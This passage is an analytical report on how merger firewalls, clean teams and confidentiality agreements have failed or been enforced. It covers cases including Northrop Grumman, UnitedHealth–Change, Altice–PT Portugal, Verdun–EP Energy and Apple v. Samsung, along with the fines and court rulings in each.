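A competing missile maker reveals its design when it orders a motor from Northrop, and a competing motor maker reveals its technology when it offers to supply Northrop's missiles. The Department of Defense's *Notice To Publicize Consent Order, Notify Public of DoD Compliance Officer* (2024) explains that the firewall must keep both kinds of information from leaking between Northrop's motor and missile businesses. The compliance officer it names is a department official who works on investment and economic security.

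The department is the only American buyer of these missiles, so it can call on engineers who understand them, and it would pay more if competition weakened. But it also needs Northrop to deliver missiles on time, so it may hesitate to start a dispute with the company.

Boeing soon questioned Northrop's compliance. In July 2019, according to SpaceNews, Boeing dropped out of the competition to replace the Air Force's Minuteman III nuclear missile because of Northrop's position in rocket motors. A Boeing spokesman quoted in Inside Defense's *Northrop says it has received 'civil investigative demand' from Federal Trade Commission* gave doubts about Northrop's compliance as one reason. Boeing's stated concern was discrimination in motor sales, not a leak.

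The FTC began investigating Northrop's compliance in October 2019. In July 2022, Northrop's chief executive denied any violation, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Northrop CEO says company complying with FTC order mandating competition* (2022). Northrop Grumman (2026) told the FTC that it had "dutifully complied" for seven years. The FTC does not seem to have announced what its investigation found. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the firewall worked, even with a government monitor and a competitor willing to complain in public.

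### The dispute over UnitedHealth's firewall

UnitedHealth Group owns UnitedHealthcare, America's largest commercial health insurer, and Optum, which sells software and other services to many rival insurers. In 2021 it agreed to buy Change Healthcare for about $13 billion. Change ran the country's largest clearinghouse, an electronic network that carries bills from doctors to insurers and returns the insurers' decisions.

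Those messages can reveal which employers an insurer covers, what discounts it gets from hospitals and how it decides which bills to pay. Just over half of commercial medical claims passed through Change's clearinghouse, and Change had the right to reuse the data from about half of those, or roughly a quarter of all claims. For many of UnitedHealthcare's main competitors, the share was between 12 and 21 per cent.

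In February 2022, the government sued to stop the purchase. The Department of Justice (2022) argued in its pretrial brief that United would gain control over its rivals' sensitive information. A company with several divisions tries to maximise its total profit, so Optum would have a reason to help UnitedHealthcare even if Optum lost some business. The government's economic expert, Gautam Gowrisankaran, thought the cost of misusing the data would be "negligible" because customers would never find out. He added that competitors would expect United to copy their ideas, and so would invest less in new ones, even if United never misused the data.

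United responded with evidence that, since 2007, it had banned its divisions from passing competitors' sensitive information to each other. The Optum unit that would absorb Change served about 220 of the country's 230 or so insurers and already held sensitive data from several of UnitedHealthcare's chief competitors. Executives testified that they knew of no case in which UnitedHealthcare had received that data. United said that betraying customers outside the group would put at risk Optum's revenue from them, which was about $63 billion the previous year. Many of those customers' contracts also let them audit how Optum protected their data. In May 2022, after the government had sued, United issued a more detailed firewall policy for the Change purchase.

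United's witnesses stressed how much Optum would lose if it were caught, while Gowrisankaran stressed how unlikely it was that anyone would notice misuse. Whether misuse is profitable depends on both. For example, if misuse would earn the insurer $200 million and getting caught would cost Optum $5 billion in lost profit, misuse would be profitable only if the chance of getting caught were below 4 per cent.

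The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for United in September 2022. The judge accepted that United had some incentive to misuse the data, but found that it had stronger reasons to protect them. He treated Optum's record as a natural experiment, because Optum already had similar data and nobody had shown that it had ever passed them on. The government's experts had not measured how much of Change's data would be new to Optum, and the government had called no competing insurer to criticise the firewall. The employees of Cigna, Aetna and Anthem whom lawyers questioned did not expect their companies to innovate less. The judge wrote that any prediction of the merger's effects had to rest on evidence about this market, and that theory could not "trump facts".

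Optum's record was an imperfect comparison because it had the right to reuse at most 4.2 per cent of the claims in its own clearinghouse, compared with about 50 per cent at Change. Executives' testimony that they knew of no breach is also limited evidence, since an Optum analyst could mention a competitor's discount to a friend at UnitedHealthcare over lunch, leaving no record, and no executive would hear about it. But the government had to prove that misuse was likely, and it had found no example after investigating for over a year. The ruling was reasonable on that evidence, but it is poor support for a general claim that firewalls work.

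Unlike PepsiCo's firewall, United's remained a company policy. The court ordered the sale of Change's software for checking claims, which competed directly with Optum's, but it did not put the firewall in its order or appoint anyone to monitor it. The government objected that United could amend or repeal the policy. The judge agreed this was possible in theory but thought United had good reasons to keep the policy.

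### Why authorities distrust conduct rules

Competition authorities usually prefer making a merging company sell a business to relying on a firewall. If PepsiCo sold a bottler, for instance, nobody would need to check what the bottler's staff told PepsiCo. A firewall restricts information sharing but leaves the motive for it in place. The authority has to monitor compliance for years and depends heavily on the company's own records. A monitor can find a file in the wrong folder but can seldom tell whether someone made a different decision because of what they knew.

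FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson made this objection in a May 2025 statement quoted in Northrop's petition to cancel its order. He wrote that remedies of this kind are "often difficult or impossible for the Commission to enforce effectively" and "therefore disfavored", and warned that they turn the FTC into a monitor of individual companies. The reluctance dates back to at least 2018, when an FTC official cited in the petition called such remedies rare.

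Selling a business isn't always a useful alternative. If Alder had to sell its half of the shared kiln, the sale would end both the risk and the cooperation. Authorities have also kept using conduct rules since Ferguson's statement. The proposed Agri Stats settlement relies on such rules and a monitor, although the settlement came from the Justice Department.

In March 2026, Northrop Grumman asked the FTC to cancel the order. It argued that eight new motor businesses had entered the market since 2018, that it now depended on competing missile makers more than they depended on it, and that the order's paperwork slowed production. Lockheed Martin, which buys the motors, told Breaking Defense (2026) that cancelling the order would "significantly limit affordable access" to the motors. The Pentagon did not publicly take a side.

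In November the FTC kept the order but limited it to large solid rocket motors, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Narrows 2018 Northrop Grumman Order to Large Solid Rocket Motors* (2026). According to the petition, no new competition for strategic missiles with very large motors (more than 30 inches across) had begun since 2018. If the FTC defines "large" similarly, the order may have little effect until the next such competition starts.

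## What competition authorities found when merging firms shared too much

Outsiders can rarely see whether a clean team or a firewall works. They learn more when a competition authority investigates a merger, because it can demand the companies' emails and later publish its findings. Most of the detail comes from two investigations, one of three American oil companies and the other of a telecoms group that bought a competitor in Portugal.

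### Daily reports from an oil company

On 26 July 2021 Verdun agreed to buy EP Energy, which produced oil in Texas and Utah, for $1.445 billion. Verdun competed with EP in Texas. Its sister company XCL, which had the same management, competed with EP in Utah and planned to take over EP's wells there. According to the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties and Equitable Relief* (2025), the buyers began using EP's data almost at once.

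Two days after signing, a Verdun sales and marketing employee contacted their counterpart at EP to discuss prices and contract terms for EP's customers in Texas. The Verdun employee used information from the data room to suggest changes to EP's prices. An EP employee who was negotiating with the customers kept consulting the Verdun employee and obtained approval for the new contracts. Verdun had also noticed that some of EP's existing prices were below the market and told EP to raise them in the next round of contracts, which EP did.

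Verdun and XCL also asked for daily reports, and on 4 August EP's chief operating officer told a group of their employees, including the chief executive and the head of operations, that they would now receive one on drilling and production. Other daily material listed EP's oil sales and shipments by customer. Several recipients of these reports worked in sales or marketing. XCL also received weekly updates on EP's drilling permits and had access to EP's geological reports. EP made no serious attempt to refuse, and nobody limited who could read the material or how they could use it.

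Some of this information could have had a proper use, because a company that will soon run another's wells needs to know how they are designed and roughly how much they produce. A list of yesterday's shipments to each customer adds little to planning for that, but a salesperson could use it to see which customers were short of oil.

### Who was running EP?

The purchase agreement also gave the buyers a large say in EP's business. EP needed their permission to hire field workers and for any operation costing more than $250,000, a low figure in oil drilling. In practice, it asked for approval of cheaper items too, such as gauges.

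On the afternoon of the signing, an EP executive asked XCL to confirm an instruction to "shut down all currently planned fracs until after the close". Fracs are the fracturing jobs that get a new well producing. XCL confirmed the instruction, and the work stopped for about three weeks. It resumed around 17 August, after the companies realised that the FTC would investigate the merger.

In September and October, EP could not deliver all the oil it had sold. XCL covered the shortfall, partly from its own supplies. EP's customers began asking XCL about EP's deliveries, sometimes without including EP.

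A clean team could have stopped Verdun's sales staff from seeing the prices in the data room, but it could not have prevented the delays to EP's wells. The approval rights would also have undermined any clean team, because whoever approves a customer contract has to know what is in it.

The companies amended the purchase agreement on 27 October 2021. EP went back to running its own business, and the exchanges stopped at around the same time. The government counted 94 days of gun jumping, from the signing to the amendment.

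### What the $5.68 million paid for

EP agreed to pay half of the $5,684,377 penalty, and XCL and Verdun the other half. The penalty was the largest for gun jumping in the United States up to then, but only about 0.4 per cent of the purchase price. Each side's share came to about $30,000 a day for the 94 days, while the legal maximum was a little over $50,000 a day for each violator.

The government charged the companies only under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, for transferring EP's business too early. In the complaint, obtaining sensitive information is one sign of an early transfer, alongside making ordinary business decisions and sharing in profits and losses. The government brought no Sherman Act charge over the daily reports, so nobody can say how much they added to the penalty.

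The companies settled without a trial and without admitting anything, according to the notice the Department of Justice published with the settlement. Still, the complaint reproduces emails about the shutdown and the daily reports, so it is hard to doubt that both existed. The companies would have had more room to dispute the consequences, because the complaint alleges only that the shutdown contributed to EP's shortages and does not estimate how much more anyone paid for oil.

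It also doesn't explain how the government discovered all this. The most likely source is the FTC's investigation of the merger, which began while the exchanges were still going on and allowed the FTC to demand internal documents.

### Altice's visits to Lisbon

Altice, a telecoms group based in the Netherlands, agreed on 9 December 2014 to buy PT Portugal from the Brazilian company Oi for €7.4 billion. Altice already owned two smaller Portuguese companies, Cabovisão and ONI, which competed with PT Portugal for television, internet and business customers. The European Commission fined Altice in *Case M.7993* (2018), a decision based largely on the companies' own emails and presentations.

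Altice finished its due diligence on 27 November 2014, without a confidentiality agreement or a clean team. Most of the exchanges that competition authorities objected to came later, when it no longer needed the data to set a price. In January 2015 its chief executive told a colleague that they would go to Lisbon "with the entire operating team" to start coordinating. Ten people from Altice attended the first meeting, including one of its founders and the heads of finance, technology and operations.

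| Date in 2015 | What PT Portugal gave Altice |
|---|---|
| 3 February | Revenue and profit margins for the first weeks of the year; plans for further price increases; monthly progress on a fibre network shared with Vodafone |
| 20 March | February's results by type of customer and service; soon afterwards, network costs for each type of area |
| 25–27 March | Monthly steps to stop business customers leaving; revenue and costs from selling network services to other operators |
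| 11 March to 15 April | Six weekly spreadsheets on new subscribers, cancellations and revenue per customer |

The weekly spreadsheets began with a request from Altice's chief operating officer, who wanted to "continue to learn the business". After the first one arrived, the officer asked for more detail on each product. Some Portuguese telecoms companies published such figures, but only as quarterly totals. If a spreadsheet showed that few customers had cancelled after a price increase, Altice could have raised prices at Cabovisão with less fear of losing business.

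PT Portugal also asked Altice to discuss the prices of its bundles of television, internet and telephone services. A presentation prepared for the March visit set out several options, the risks of each, and how PT Portugal might retaliate against competitors. Altice also sent PT Portugal detailed monthly accounts for its business in Belgium and Luxembourg.

People at both companies raised concerns. Before the last visit, PT Portugal's finance chief advised talking only to board members, "without details", to avoid trouble with the authorities. The technical staff stayed away, but the presentations went ahead. Altice's head of business sales told its chief operating officer that some of the emails seemed "premature in the pre-closing period". The Commission found no sign that Altice did anything in response.

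### A newspaper story and a week to spare

On 26 February 2015, the day after Altice formally notified the Commission of the deal, the newspaper *Diário Económico* reported that Altice was already at PT Portugal to take control. On 13 April, the Commission asked Altice what the companies had discussed at their meetings. A week later it approved the purchase, on condition that Altice sell Cabovisão and ONI.

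The Commission kept asking questions after it approved the deal. Altice listed three visits, and the Commission demanded documents about them. In March 2016 it ordered Altice to hand over the complete mailboxes of several employees at both companies. It issued its decision two years later. The merger review allowed the Commission to ask questions, but it was a newspaper story that prompted them. Without the story, the Commission might have approved the deal without learning about the weekly spreadsheets.

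The emails also showed that Altice had taken part in PT Portugal's decisions. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Gun Jumping in M&A* (2021) explains that the purchase agreement required Altice's consent for changes to pricing policies and for many contracts worth more than €5 million. After a month, that limit fell to €1 million, although PT Portugal's annual revenue was about €2.5 billion. The Commission found seven occasions when Altice got involved in particular decisions, such as a marketing campaign for mobile phones. It counted the information exchanges as further evidence that Altice was behaving like an owner.

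### Altice's "actual and practical clean team"

Altice argued that clean teams are hard to use in practice, because a buyer can't understand a business from aggregated and anonymous figures. It said its top management was only about ten people, who therefore formed the "actual and practical clean team" for the deal. Nobody who managed Cabovisão or ONI belonged to the group. Altice also said that most of the information was too general to be sensitive, and that nobody had shown that Altice had used any of it against competitors.

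The European Commission rejected the comparison with a clean team. No agreement bound these executives to keep the data confidential or limited how they could use it. They ran the group's operations and also handled PT Portugal's requests for consent. The Commission accepted that a buyer may need detailed data to value a business, but Altice had finished that work the previous November. The Commission did not think it had to show that Altice had used the data, because asking for and receiving figures that only an owner was entitled to was itself evidence of early control.

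Altice was partly right, since aggregated figures can mislead a buyer. But that is a reason to give the details to specialists who will not run either business, and Altice gave them to its top executives. An executive who oversees a whole group can change a subsidiary's prices without showing its managers the competitor's figures that prompted the change. A judge thought Sysco's chief legal officer was too close to competitive decisions, and the same standard would have excluded Altice's chief operating officer.

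Altice's better argument was that it had offered from the start to sell both Portuguese subsidiaries, so any harm to competition was hypothetical. The Commission replied that Altice still owned them during the review and that, even after selling them, it would still know what it had learned.

The Commission concluded that Altice had been at least negligent. Part of its evidence was an internal Altice note on gun jumping, which banned exchanges about clients and prices and warned of "very heavy fines". But the note dates from April 2015, after the three visits. On 17 April, the day it answered the Commission's first questions, Altice attached the note to a confidentiality letter for people working on a separate project. The note is therefore weak evidence of what Altice knew in February, and the emails expressing worry about the March visit are more convincing.

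### What two courts upheld

The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, dismissed Altice's challenge to the decision but cut one of the two fines by €6.22 million (General Court of the European Union, *Le Tribunal rejette le recours d'Altice Europe*, 2021). The judges agreed that the consent rights went too far and, as Cleary Gottlieb explains, that Altice had wrongly intervened in six of the seven decisions. The exception was a plan to add a television channel for dogs. The judges thought such an unusual channel could have damaged PT Portugal's image, so Altice might have had a legitimate reason to be consulted.

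The General Court also agreed that the information exchanges helped show that Altice had exercised control. But according to the National Law Review's *EU General Court Clarifies Rules Gun Jumping*, the court did not discuss the Commission's point about the missing clean team. So the court did not specifically endorse the Commission's rejection of Altice's "practical" clean team, though that rejection seems right.

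Altice appealed again, arguing that the Commission had treated the exchanges as gun jumping in themselves. In *Arrêt de la Cour (troisième chambre)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union admitted that some of the Commission's wording was ambiguous. But it concluded that the decision as a whole used the exchanges only as part of the proof that Altice had influenced PT Portugal's business.

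Altice also argued that it was irrational for merger law to cover an exchange if the deal closed and for Article 101 to cover the same exchange if it didn't. The judges answered that merger law applies to exchanges that contribute to a takeover, while Article 101 still applies to coordination outside a takeover. Companies can't know whether a deal will close, so they would be wise to comply with both from the start.

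Altice had more success challenging the fines. The Commission had fined it €62.25 million for carrying out the deal before notifying it, and another €62.25 million for doing so before approval. Lawyers treat the first offence as instantaneous, while the second lasted more than four months. LexBlog's *European Court of Justice Confirms Altice's Gun Jumping Violation* (2023) explains that the Commission had not said why such different offences deserved the same fine. The Court of Justice reduced the first fine to €52,912,500, partly because Altice had contacted the Commission before signing the deal.

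Altice therefore owed €115,162,500 in total, about 1.6 per cent of the purchase price. The Court of Justice of the European Union noted that the two fines together came to less than 0.5 per cent of Altice's revenue in 2017. None of the reductions related to the exchange of information. Neither the courts nor the American settlement assigned a separate amount to that exchange.

### Cases about information alone, and one about an arena

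Two older American cases come closer to showing how authorities treat an information exchange on its own. In 1998 the FTC settled with Insilco, which had bought a competing maker of aluminium tubes two years earlier. The FTC alleged that, before the purchase, Insilco asked for and received its competitor's current prices and pricing plans for individual customers. A clean team could have studied those prices and given Insilco's managers only a valuation. The FTC also objected to the purchase. The FTC's order restricted similar exchanges in future but imposed no fine.

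The FTC's 2013 case against Bosley, the hair transplant company, concerned only the exchange of information. According to the FTC, the chief executives of Bosley and its competitor Hair Club had for at least four years told each other about future products, minimum prices, discounts, and where they planned to expand or withdraw. The FTC discovered this while reviewing the purchase of Hair Club by Bosley's parent company. It allowed the purchase, and Bosley settled the case without a fine, agreeing to stop the exchanges and train its staff. Like the reports that Agri Stats sent to meat processors, these exchanges did not arise from a merger. They had started years before the deal, so a clean team set up for it would have come too late to prevent them.

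Control mattered more in the Justice Department's 2024 case against Legends, which manages stadiums and other venues. Legends had won a contract to run a California arena that its competitor ASM Global was managing, then agreed to buy ASM for about $2.3 billion. The department alleged that Legends let ASM keep running the arena while the merger was under review, and that the two companies exchanged sensitive information several times. Legends paid $3.5 million to settle, without admitting the allegations.

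| Case | Main reason for the sanction | Fine | Share of deal value | Did a court test the facts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insilco, 1998 | Exchange of prices, and the merger itself | None | – | No, settled |
| Bosley, 2013 | Exchange of plans and prices | None | – | No, settled |
| Altice, 2018 | Control of the target | €115.2 million after appeals | 1.6 per cent | Yes, two courts upheld most of the decision |
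| Legends, 2024 | Control of a contract | $3.5 million | 0.15 per cent | No, settled |
| XCL, Verdun and EP, 2025 | Control of the target | $5.68 million | 0.4 per cent | No, settled |

The fines reflect differences in the law more than differences in harm. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act sets a daily penalty for gun jumping, but the FTC can't normally fine a company for a first violation of the FTC Act. Four years of talks between Bosley and Hair Club may have hurt customers more than Legends' arrangement over a single arena, but only Legends had to pay a fine.

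European law also allows large fines for exchanges outside a takeover. In June 2025 the European Commission fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million. Delivery Hero had bought a minority stake in Glovo in 2018 and took control of it in 2022. Between those dates, the two exchanged sensitive information, agreed not to hire each other's staff and divided up national markets. Both companies admitted the conduct in a settlement. The fine covered all three practices, so we can't tell how large it would have been for the exchange alone either. The case shows that a company with a minority stake in a competitor may need a firewall, because it could learn the competitor's plans long before anyone proposes a merger.

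### Are the fines large enough?

Comparing a fine with the profit from breaking the rules and the chance of getting caught is more important than comparing it with the price of a whole company, because a fine will nearly always look small next to that price.

PT Portugal earned roughly €920 million in revenue between the signing and the Commission's approval, and Altice's fines came to about an eighth of that. Altice seems unlikely to have gained as much as it was fined from a few months of receiving spreadsheets and exercising vetoes, although a company that thought it had only a one-in-twenty chance of being caught might still take the risk.

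The American penalties are weaker deterrents. XCL evidently valued early control highly. It told EP's owners that it would not give up its immediate approval rights, and pointed out that the deposit on offer would more than cover the damage from 60 days of delayed production. A penalty of $5.68 million, shared with two other companies, might not have changed its mind. The bigger burden may have been the settlement's ten years of training, inspections and reports, and the more than three years of uncertainty before the government filed its case.

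### Why the cases can't show how often clean teams fail

The oil companies and Altice had no working clean team, and Bosley's exchanges were outside any merger process. These cases are good evidence of what can happen without safeguards. For example, a Verdun employee started using EP's data in price negotiations within two days. But the cases can't show how often information leaks from a clean team with proper rules, because authorities are much more likely to find some leaks than others.

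Suppose competitors agree to 1,000 mergers. In 900 they use clean teams, and information leaks from 5 per cent of those, or 45. In the other 100 they take no precautions, and information leaks from half, or 50. Authorities might discover one in ten of the leaks where companies took no precautions, because those companies email each other prices. They might discover only one in a hundred of the clean team leaks, because a team member who passes on a hint over dinner leaves almost no trace.

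On these invented numbers, the authorities would bring roughly five cases against companies without clean teams and probably none against companies with them. Anyone who read only the cases would conclude that clean teams hardly ever leak, even though they account for 45 of the 95 leaks. The list of cases would look much the same if clean teams had leaked in five mergers instead of 45.

Real investigations are selective in similar ways. American authorities demand many internal documents in only a few per cent of the mergers that companies report to them. They concentrate on deals that might harm competition, where a leak would do most damage. But they may never see the emails from a small deal, or from talks that collapsed before the companies reported a deal.

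Even a thorough search finds mainly what people wrote down. Altice and PT Portugal held a conference call on 27 February 2015, a week after PT Portugal's chief executive asked to discuss the pricing of its bundles. The European Commission had whole mailboxes to search but found no minutes of the call.

Authorities can also discover an exchange outside merger review. The Commission began looking into Delivery Hero after receiving information from a national authority and an anonymous tip. But tips are also biased, because they reveal only exchanges that somebody noticed and was willing to report. To learn how often clean teams leak, an authority would have to check a random sample of mergers, including ones that nobody had complained about.

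## Misuse and accidents by people who had lawful access

The oil companies and Altice had no working safeguards. In five other American disputes, a confidentiality agreement or court order was in force, but secrets still reached the wrong people or were used for the wrong purpose. Courts ruled on the failure in four of these disputes, and the rulings give far more detail than the companies would have volunteered.

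### Black boxes with the words still underneath

In 2007 the FTC asked a court to stop Whole Foods from buying Wild Oats, a competing organic food seller. The FTC held Whole Foods' internal plans as evidence, and Whole Foods said the court had twice ordered them kept under seal. FTC lawyers shaded the secret passages black before filing a document electronically, but the words underneath were still in the file.

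Court officials replaced the file with a properly redacted version, but the Associated Press had already downloaded the first one. The Los Angeles Times' *Court files reveal Whole Foods plans* reported that Whole Foods meant to close 30 or more Wild Oats stores. The file also described how Whole Foods negotiated with suppliers to drive up Walmart's costs. Whole Foods could not have chosen a more careful recipient, because the FTC can demand such documents.

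### One missed redaction and 200 readers

Apple and Samsung had to exchange secrets during their patent lawsuit in California. A protective order, which is a court order limiting who may read documents from a lawsuit, kept Apple's patent licence terms from nearly all Samsung employees but let Samsung's outside lawyers and experts read them. One expert, David Teece, described Apple's licences with Nokia and Ericsson in a report on damages. Samsung's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, had to remove those terms before sending the report to Samsung. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Sanctions* (2014) describes what went wrong.

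| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | A junior lawyer working late missed a redaction. The firm put the report on a server and emailed more than 90 Samsung employees instructions for opening it |
| March to December 2012 | Samsung staff downloaded the report and passed it on. More than 200 people without permission eventually received it |
| December 2012 | The junior lawyer noticed the mistake and told two senior colleagues. One asked a Samsung lawyer to delete the latest copy, but nobody looked for the others |
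| January 2013 | The firm sent a corrected copy, along with emails showing where the secrets were in the old one |
| May 2013 | The same Samsung lawyer sent the firm a copy that still contained the secrets, and the firm did nothing |
| June 2013 | A Samsung executive, negotiating a licence with Nokia, allegedly recited the terms of Nokia's licence with Apple |

According to Nokia, the executive said that Samsung's lawyers had supplied the terms and that "all information leaks". The executive later claimed to have estimated the number from public sources and to have only pretended to be certain. Nokia went to court on 1 July. Quinn Emanuel told Nokia about the leak two weeks later and Apple's lawyers on 1 August, more than seven months after the junior lawyer had noticed the mistake. Apple and Nokia might never have found out about the leak if the executive had kept quiet.

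There may also have been a second leak. Nine Samsung employees were allowed to see a spreadsheet of Apple's licences with the companies' names removed. One of them, the Samsung lawyer in the table above, picked out Nokia's licence and sent its terms to a colleague. The lawyer later said this had been easy because only one entry was in euros. The judge doubted this explanation, partly because the lawyer had not mentioned it when testifying a few days earlier. The judge also did not believe the lawyer's claim never to have used the badly redacted report. But the deduction is plausible, and Alder's clean team could identify Hollow River Dam from a signing date in a similar way.

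The judge imposed no penalty for the missed redaction, since such mistakes happen every day. He blamed the firm for having nobody check the junior lawyer's work, and Samsung for sending lawsuit documents to hundreds of people who had no part in the case. He also penalised the firm's failure to tell Apple promptly. He said the disclosure was itself a substantial harm, rejecting Samsung's argument that it did no harm because nobody had used the terms.

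Apple and Nokia asked for penalties including a ten-year ban on Quinn Emanuel representing anyone against Nokia. The judge refused, but made the firm responsible for having every copy deleted within 14 days. For the rest of the litigation, each side also had to send its redacted documents to the other's lawyers for approval before using them. In June 2014 the judge ordered Samsung and the firm to pay about $1.15 million of Nokia's legal costs and $890,000 of Apple's, according to the ABA Journal.

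A commentator at Patently-O (2014) thought people would not take reasonable care with protective orders, because violations are seldom discovered and have few consequences when they are. This is a good objection, since $2 million is a small sum to Samsung. The approval rule was probably more useful than the money, because the owner of a secret has the best reason to check that it is gone. But owners also make mistakes, and MacRumors' *Apple Released Confidential License Terms with Nokia While Sanctioning Samsung* (2014) reports that Apple itself released the Nokia terms during the dispute.

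### A friendly merger's data in a hostile bid

Martin Marietta and Vulcan, America's two largest producers of crushed stone and similar materials, began discussing a merger in spring 2010. They signed two confidentiality agreements. One allowed each company to use the other's information only to evaluate a deal "between" them. The other covered their lawyers' joint work on competition law, which they could use only for the deal "being discussed".

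Martin Marietta had asked for much of the strict wording itself. Its chief executive feared a hostile bid, in which a buyer appeals to a company's shareholders without its directors' approval. At Martin Marietta's request, the first agreement also protected any analysis based on the other side's data.

Vulcan ended the talks in June 2011. That December, Martin Marietta made a hostile bid, worth $5.3 billion according to Analysis Group's *Martin Marietta Materials, Inc. v. Vulcan Materials Company*, and tried to elect four of its own candidates to Vulcan's board. Martin Marietta's public filings described the secret talks and Vulcan's views on the possible savings, so Vulcan could discover the disclosure without an investigation. Vulcan needed internal documents, which came out in the lawsuit, to show that Martin Marietta had also used the data to plan the bid.

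In *Martin Marietta Materials, Inc. v. Vulcan Materials Company*, Delaware's Court of Chancery (Strine, 2012) relied mainly on the timing of one estimate. Until early March 2011, Martin Marietta's internal documents put the savings from a merger at about $200 million a year. On 8 March, its finance chief met Vulcan's, learned how many people Vulcan employed in each function and details of its new software, and that night wrote a memo raising the estimate to as much as $300 million. Martin Marietta's bankers and board had the new number within days. The increase made it easier for the company to justify paying a premium for Vulcan, and the court could find no logical explanation for it other than that meeting.

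Once Martin Marietta began planning the hostile bid, it tried to set Vulcan's information aside. Its chief lawyer collected documents in a box, but the box contained none of the chief executive's papers. A banker forwarded a spreadsheet of Vulcan's data to a colleague with a warning that they probably shouldn't use it, and the colleague read it anyway. The outside competition lawyers said they had started a fresh analysis, but their emails showed that they were reading the old files. They also left out a market that they had considered a high risk before meeting Vulcan's lawyers in 2010.

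Strine noted that Martin Marietta had not tried to use a clean team, probably because it couldn't exclude its chief executive and finance chief. He blocked the bid for four months, and the company withdrew it. Because Vulcan elected directors once a year, the order delayed the attempt to change its board until 2013. The first agreement helped Vulcan get this remedy because it stated that money would not be enough to make up for a breach.

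In *Martin Marietta Materials, Inc. v. Vulcan Materials Company* (Jacobs 2012), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the order on narrower grounds. It found that Martin Marietta had improperly used and disclosed information covered by the lawyers' agreement, and had improperly disclosed information covered by the other agreement. It did not decide whether using Vulcan's data for a hostile bid also broke that other agreement. Martin Marietta no longer denied using the data, but argued that the agreements did not forbid it.

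### Larger companies that became competitors

Phillips 66, a large oil refiner, began talks in 2017 about buying Propel Fuels or forming a joint venture with it. Propel sold low-carbon petrol and diesel in California. Proskauer's *Massive $800 Million Verdict in Landmark Trade Secret Case* (2025) reports that Propel shared its confidential information under a non-disclosure agreement. Phillips 66 ended the talks in August 2018 and moved quickly to build its own renewable diesel business in California, so Propel could see that Phillips 66 had become a competitor.

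Propel sued, and in October 2024 a jury awarded it $604.9 million. The jury based the award on what it thought Phillips 66 had gained rather than on Propel's losses. Claims Journal (2024) reports that the jury agreed Phillips 66 had taken Propel's secrets while pretending to study a possible purchase. Phillips 66 said it remained confident in its case.

Because the jury had found the conduct wilful and malicious, Propel asked for a further $1.2 billion in punitive damages. The judge thought this "would go too far" and awarded $195 million instead, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge awards $195M in punitive damages against Phillips 66* (2025). With interest, the total came to more than $833 million, Fuels Market News reports. In October 2025 the judge refused a new trial and said the jury's findings were well supported by the evidence, according to Salvatore's *Phillips 66 Can't Undo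 $805M Trade Secrets Trial Loss* (2025). No appeal court seems to have ruled on the case by late 2026.

Boeing similarly received secrets from Zunum Aero, which was developing hybrid-electric aircraft, while considering an investment and possible joint projects. The agreements limited what Boeing could use the secrets for, and Zunum sued in 2020, alleging that Boeing had used or disclosed them for other purposes. In May 2024 a jury found that Boeing had misused 11 of 19 alleged trade secrets. According to the Ninth Circuit (2025), Boeing had also broken one of two contracts and interfered with Zunum's dealings with a possible investor, Safran.

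The jury awarded Zunum $67.08 million for its losses from the misuse, $14.15 million for Boeing's gains and $11.56 million for the interference. The trial judge cancelled the verdict, but the Ninth Circuit reversed his decision in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Boeing $72 Million Trade Secrets Loss Revived, Judge Removed* (2025) reports that the court also removed the judge from the case because his rulings for Boeing, combined with late disclosures that his wife had acquired Boeing shares, could look like bias. IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Boeing’s Bid to Rehear Appeal of Trade Secret Loss* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the appeals court refused to rehear the case.

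### What would have prevented each failure?

The five cases involve four types of failure, and no single safeguard would have prevented them all.

| Failure | Better technology | Different people | Stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed redaction (Whole Foods, and the first mistake in Apple v. Samsung) | Would have prevented the Whole Foods leak: software can delete hidden text. It might still miss a secret that nobody has marked | A second reader would probably have caught Quinn Emanuel's mistake | Little effect on an honest mistake, though it might persuade a firm to pay for the second reader |
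| Wrong recipient (Apple v. Samsung) | Would have limited the damage: individual logins and a ban on downloads | Far fewer than 90 recipients would have helped | Could have encouraged the firm to report the leak in December 2012 |
| Forbidden purpose (Martin Marietta, Boeing) | Little help, since the readers had permission | Only partly | Could help, if the company expected someone to prove misuse |
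| Retained knowledge (Phillips 66) | Could remove files, but not what people remember | Would help if nobody who saw the data later worked on the competing business | Could help, on the same condition |

Having outside advisers read Vulcan's data might not have prevented the hostile bid. They could have studied Vulcan's staffing and told Martin Marietta's chief executive only that a merger would save up to $300 million a year. That report would have been properly aggregated, but the savings figure was what made the bid attractive. A clean team controls who sees the details, but the company that receives its conclusions can still use them for a purpose the other company never accepted.

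A standstill, which is a promise not to make a hostile bid for a fixed period, would have dealt with this more directly. Jacobs explains that a standstill applies whether or not the bidder uses confidential information, so Vulcan would have had to prove only that Martin Marietta had made a bid, which was public. The two companies never discussed a standstill, probably because both assumed that any deal would be friendly.

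Restricting the individuals who studied Propel's data would have been safer for Propel than asking Phillips 66 to stay out of renewable diesel for several years. A promise to stay out would have kept a potential competitor from entering the market, and might have broken competition law. If only those individuals were restricted, Phillips 66 could still have entered the market with other staff.

Stronger penalties can deter misuse, but they have to exceed the gain by enough to offset the chance of escaping them. If Phillips 66 gained $604.9 million, taking only that sum away would leave it no worse off than if it had behaved properly, and it would keep the money if nobody sued. The extra $195 million raised the potential loss to $799.9 million, but misuse would still have been profitable on average if the chance of losing in court was below 604.9 ÷ 799.9, or about 76 per cent. If the extra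 sum had been the $1.2 billion that Propel requested as punishment, the threshold would have fallen to about 34 per cent. These calculations leave out interest, legal fees and damage to the company's reputation, all of which make misuse less attractive.

### How can anyone prove misuse?

A company that enters a competitor's market after failed talks will usually say that it developed the business on its own. Suppose Alder beats Birch to a contract by $1 a tonne a few months after their talks fail. Before learning of the result, Birch thought there was a 10 per cent chance that Alder was misusing Birch's prices. Birch estimates that Alder would win by so little 80 per cent of the time if it used those prices and 20 per cent if it did not.

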